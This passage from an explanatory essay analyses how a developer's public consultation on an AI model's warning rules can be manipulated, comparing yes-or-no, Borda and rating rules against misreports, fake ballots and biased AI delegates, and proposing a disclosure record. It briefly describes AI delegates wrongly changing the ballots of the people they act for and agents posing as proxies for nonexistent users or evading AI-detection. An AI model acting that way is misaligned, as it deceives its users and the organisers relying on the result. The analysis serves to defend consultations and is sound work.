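| 260 | C B D A |
| 200 | D C B A |

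B wins with 2,040 points, ahead of C with 1,960, A with 1,140 and D with 860. The same 540 people who said yes to unrequested warnings prefer B to C.

People can now get a better result by misreporting their rankings. If 41 of the 260 people who like C best submit C D A B, B loses 82 points and C wins. If everyone then ranks the rival option last, with 540 ballots of B A D C and 460 of C D A B, B wins again. But C falls from a close second to last place, and A comes second even though 460 people like it least.

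The other threats grow too. Each fake ballot can close the gap by 3 points, so 27 are enough instead of 81. If biased delegates submit C D A B for everyone, they reverse the result once they make up about 9% of the 300, down from 25%.

Recruiting more people makes a consultation harder to manipulate, but how much harder depends on how evenly public opinion is split. *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?* (Xia, 2012) showed that the square-root pattern for coalitions also applies to fake and changed ballots under most familiar voting rules. If the public is evenly split between the top two options, overturning the result of a consultation 100 times larger typically takes only about ten times as many fake or changed ballots. It typically takes about 100 times as many if one option has a clear lead.

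Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) found in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* that, for coalitions around the square root of the number of participants, the chance of success rises smoothly with size. The developer therefore can't rely on a sharp cut-off below which a coalition is harmless.

### Asking for a rating

The developer could instead ask how readily the assistant should offer warnings, from 0 to 10, and adopt the rule if the average is above 5. Suppose the 540 supporters answer 7 and the 460 opponents answer 3. The average is 5.16, so the rule passes. If 54 opponents exaggerate by answering 0, the average falls just below 5. It also falls below 5 if someone adds 33 fake ratings of 0, or if about 10% of the delegates answer 0 for everyone.

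OpenAI's CoVal dataset shows how much a scoring formula can reward exaggeration. Participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own, which only they rated. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, describe one way to weight a criterion:

weight = average rating × fourth root of the number of people who rated it

A criterion that one person writes and rates 10 weighs as much as one that 16 people rate 5 on average, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Participants who want influence always do best by giving their own criterion a 10. Hitzig and colleagues call the method experimental and say other ways of combining the ratings may be better.

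If the developer adopts the rule when the median is above 5, exaggerating no longer helps. The median is above 5 when more than half of people answer above 5, so the other figures are again the same as in the yes-or-no vote.

| Design | Misreports that reverse the result | Fake ballots that reverse it | Biased share of 300 delegates that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | No gain possible | 81 | 25% |
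| Four options, Borda | 41 | 27 | 9% |
| Average rating | 54 | 33 | 10% |
| Median rating | No gain possible | 81 | 25% |

When people submit rankings, a better counting method can't fully solve the problem of fake participants. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that if people may rank the options in any order, no rule that picks a winner without using chance can meet three conditions at once: nobody gains by voting under extra names, nobody does worse by taking part, and all options are treated alike.

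### How one defence can expose another weakness

Suppose the developer returns to the yes-or-no vote and adds strict identity checks. At $20 per borrowed identity, 81 fake votes cost $1,620 instead of a few dollars. But the figure for biased delegates stays at 25%, because every delegate acts for a verified person.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) discusses one remedy, capping AI agents' share of the vote, for online organisations whose members vote on decisions. In this consultation, a cap of 74 delegates would be low enough, because if they all said no, they would be expected to change only about 40 ballots. But the developer has to set the cap before it knows the margin, so it should also publish the result among people who cast their own ballots.

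Delegates can also get around a badly designed identity check. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes agents that openly present themselves as AI but claim to act for a user who doesn't exist. The check therefore has to confirm that there is a real person behind the delegate.

Strict checks can distort the result by driving honest people away. If 81 of the 540 yes voters (15%) refuse to show a document and every no voter complies, the no side wins even without an attacker.

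Software that looks for AI-written answers is a weak substitute. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing detectors did little better than chance against agents that kept up a persona, although combining clues from the agents' behaviour helped. Asking respondents whether they are AI may catch some agents, since those tested in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) often admitted to being AI and refused surveys that weren't meant for them. An attacker would presumably choose agents that don't do this, or instruct them not to.

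Any of these filters may remove genuine ballots, so the developer should publish the result with and without the suspicious ballots. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) compares results in this way for several surveys. In this consultation, a filter that removed 81 more yes votes than no votes would reverse the result.

The developer could also make the rule harder to adopt. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) study voting rules that add virtual votes for the status quo in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*. If the developer fears up to 100 fake yes votes, it can add 100 virtual no votes. The proposal would then fail, with 540 votes for and 560 against, while one with a 600–400 majority would still pass by 600 to 500. But the virtual votes would also make fake no votes more powerful, since opponents could defeat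 that more popular proposal with 101 of them instead of 201.

Meir and colleagues also prove how far this approach can go. Let σ be the share of fake voters and μ the share of genuine people who don't vote, both out of everyone, fake or genuine. The developer might want two guarantees: that fakes can't force through a change most genuine people oppose, and that they can't block one when every genuine person who votes wants it. A rule can give both only if

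3σ + 2μ < 1

This is impossible once half the population stays away, even with no fakes, because the absent people might all disagree with those who vote. A consultation that hears from 1,000 people in a country of millions can't come close to achieving it.

The condition is much easier to meet if the people who vote are a large random sample of the genuine public. It then becomes 3σ + μ < 1, which means fewer than a third of the ballots cast may be fake. An organiser that recruits a random sample therefore needs less protection from its voting rule, provided that most people invited reply or that those who don't reply hold similar views to those who do.

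### A record for an outside reviewer

A reviewer can repeat most of this assessment if the developer publishes the right facts. AAPOR's disclosure rules for survey researchers are a model for much of what to publish. Members must disclose the question wording, how they recruited people, their checks for bots and duplicates, any follow-up contacts and their use of AI. They must also say if they did nothing to ensure data quality. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers who can't answer an item about AI should explain why.

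Rothschild and colleagues advise against reporting the number of AI instances, because it is often ambiguous and is a poor guide to quality. That makes sense for most surveys, but if a consultation counts simulated answers, a reviewer needs their number and results to subtract them. The main addition that consultations need is the number of false or biased ballots that would reverse the result, which is informative even for a very large survey. In the Public Record, 47% of people chose legal liability for AI companies as one of their top three ways to make AI benefit humanity, and 44% chose putting safety before growth. About 1,600 fake participants who chose safety before growth but not liability would be enough to reverse that order.

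For the invented consultation, with 300 delegates and the larger follow-up check, the record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | The developer paid for and ran the consultation; an outside statistician checked the count |
| Question and rule | Full wording attached; yes or no by simple majority, fixed before voting opened |
| Participants | 1,000 people, drawn at random from a volunteer panel of 100,000 |
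| Result | 540 yes, 460 no, a lead of 80 |
| Sampling error | About 3 points for the panel; no reliable figure for the wider public |
| Misreports | No gain possible on this question |
| What would make the published majority false | 81 fake yes votes, 41 delegate ballots wrongly changed to yes, or a mixture |
| Identity checks | Documents checked at enrolment; 160 yes voters contacted, 100 replied and all confirmed; probably no more than 16 fake yes votes if the others are similar |
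| Exclusions | 12 duplicate ballots; 547 yes to 465 no with them included |
| Delegates | 300, all using one company's model, voted 162 to 138; people voting for themselves, 378 to 322; a check of 100 users found six ballots wrongly changed to yes and two to no, so probably no more than 29 net errors |
| Simulations | 200 personas, 20% in favour; left out of the result |
| Still unknown | Whether the 60 people who didn't reply exist; whether anyone sold their vote; whether the panel's views match the public's |
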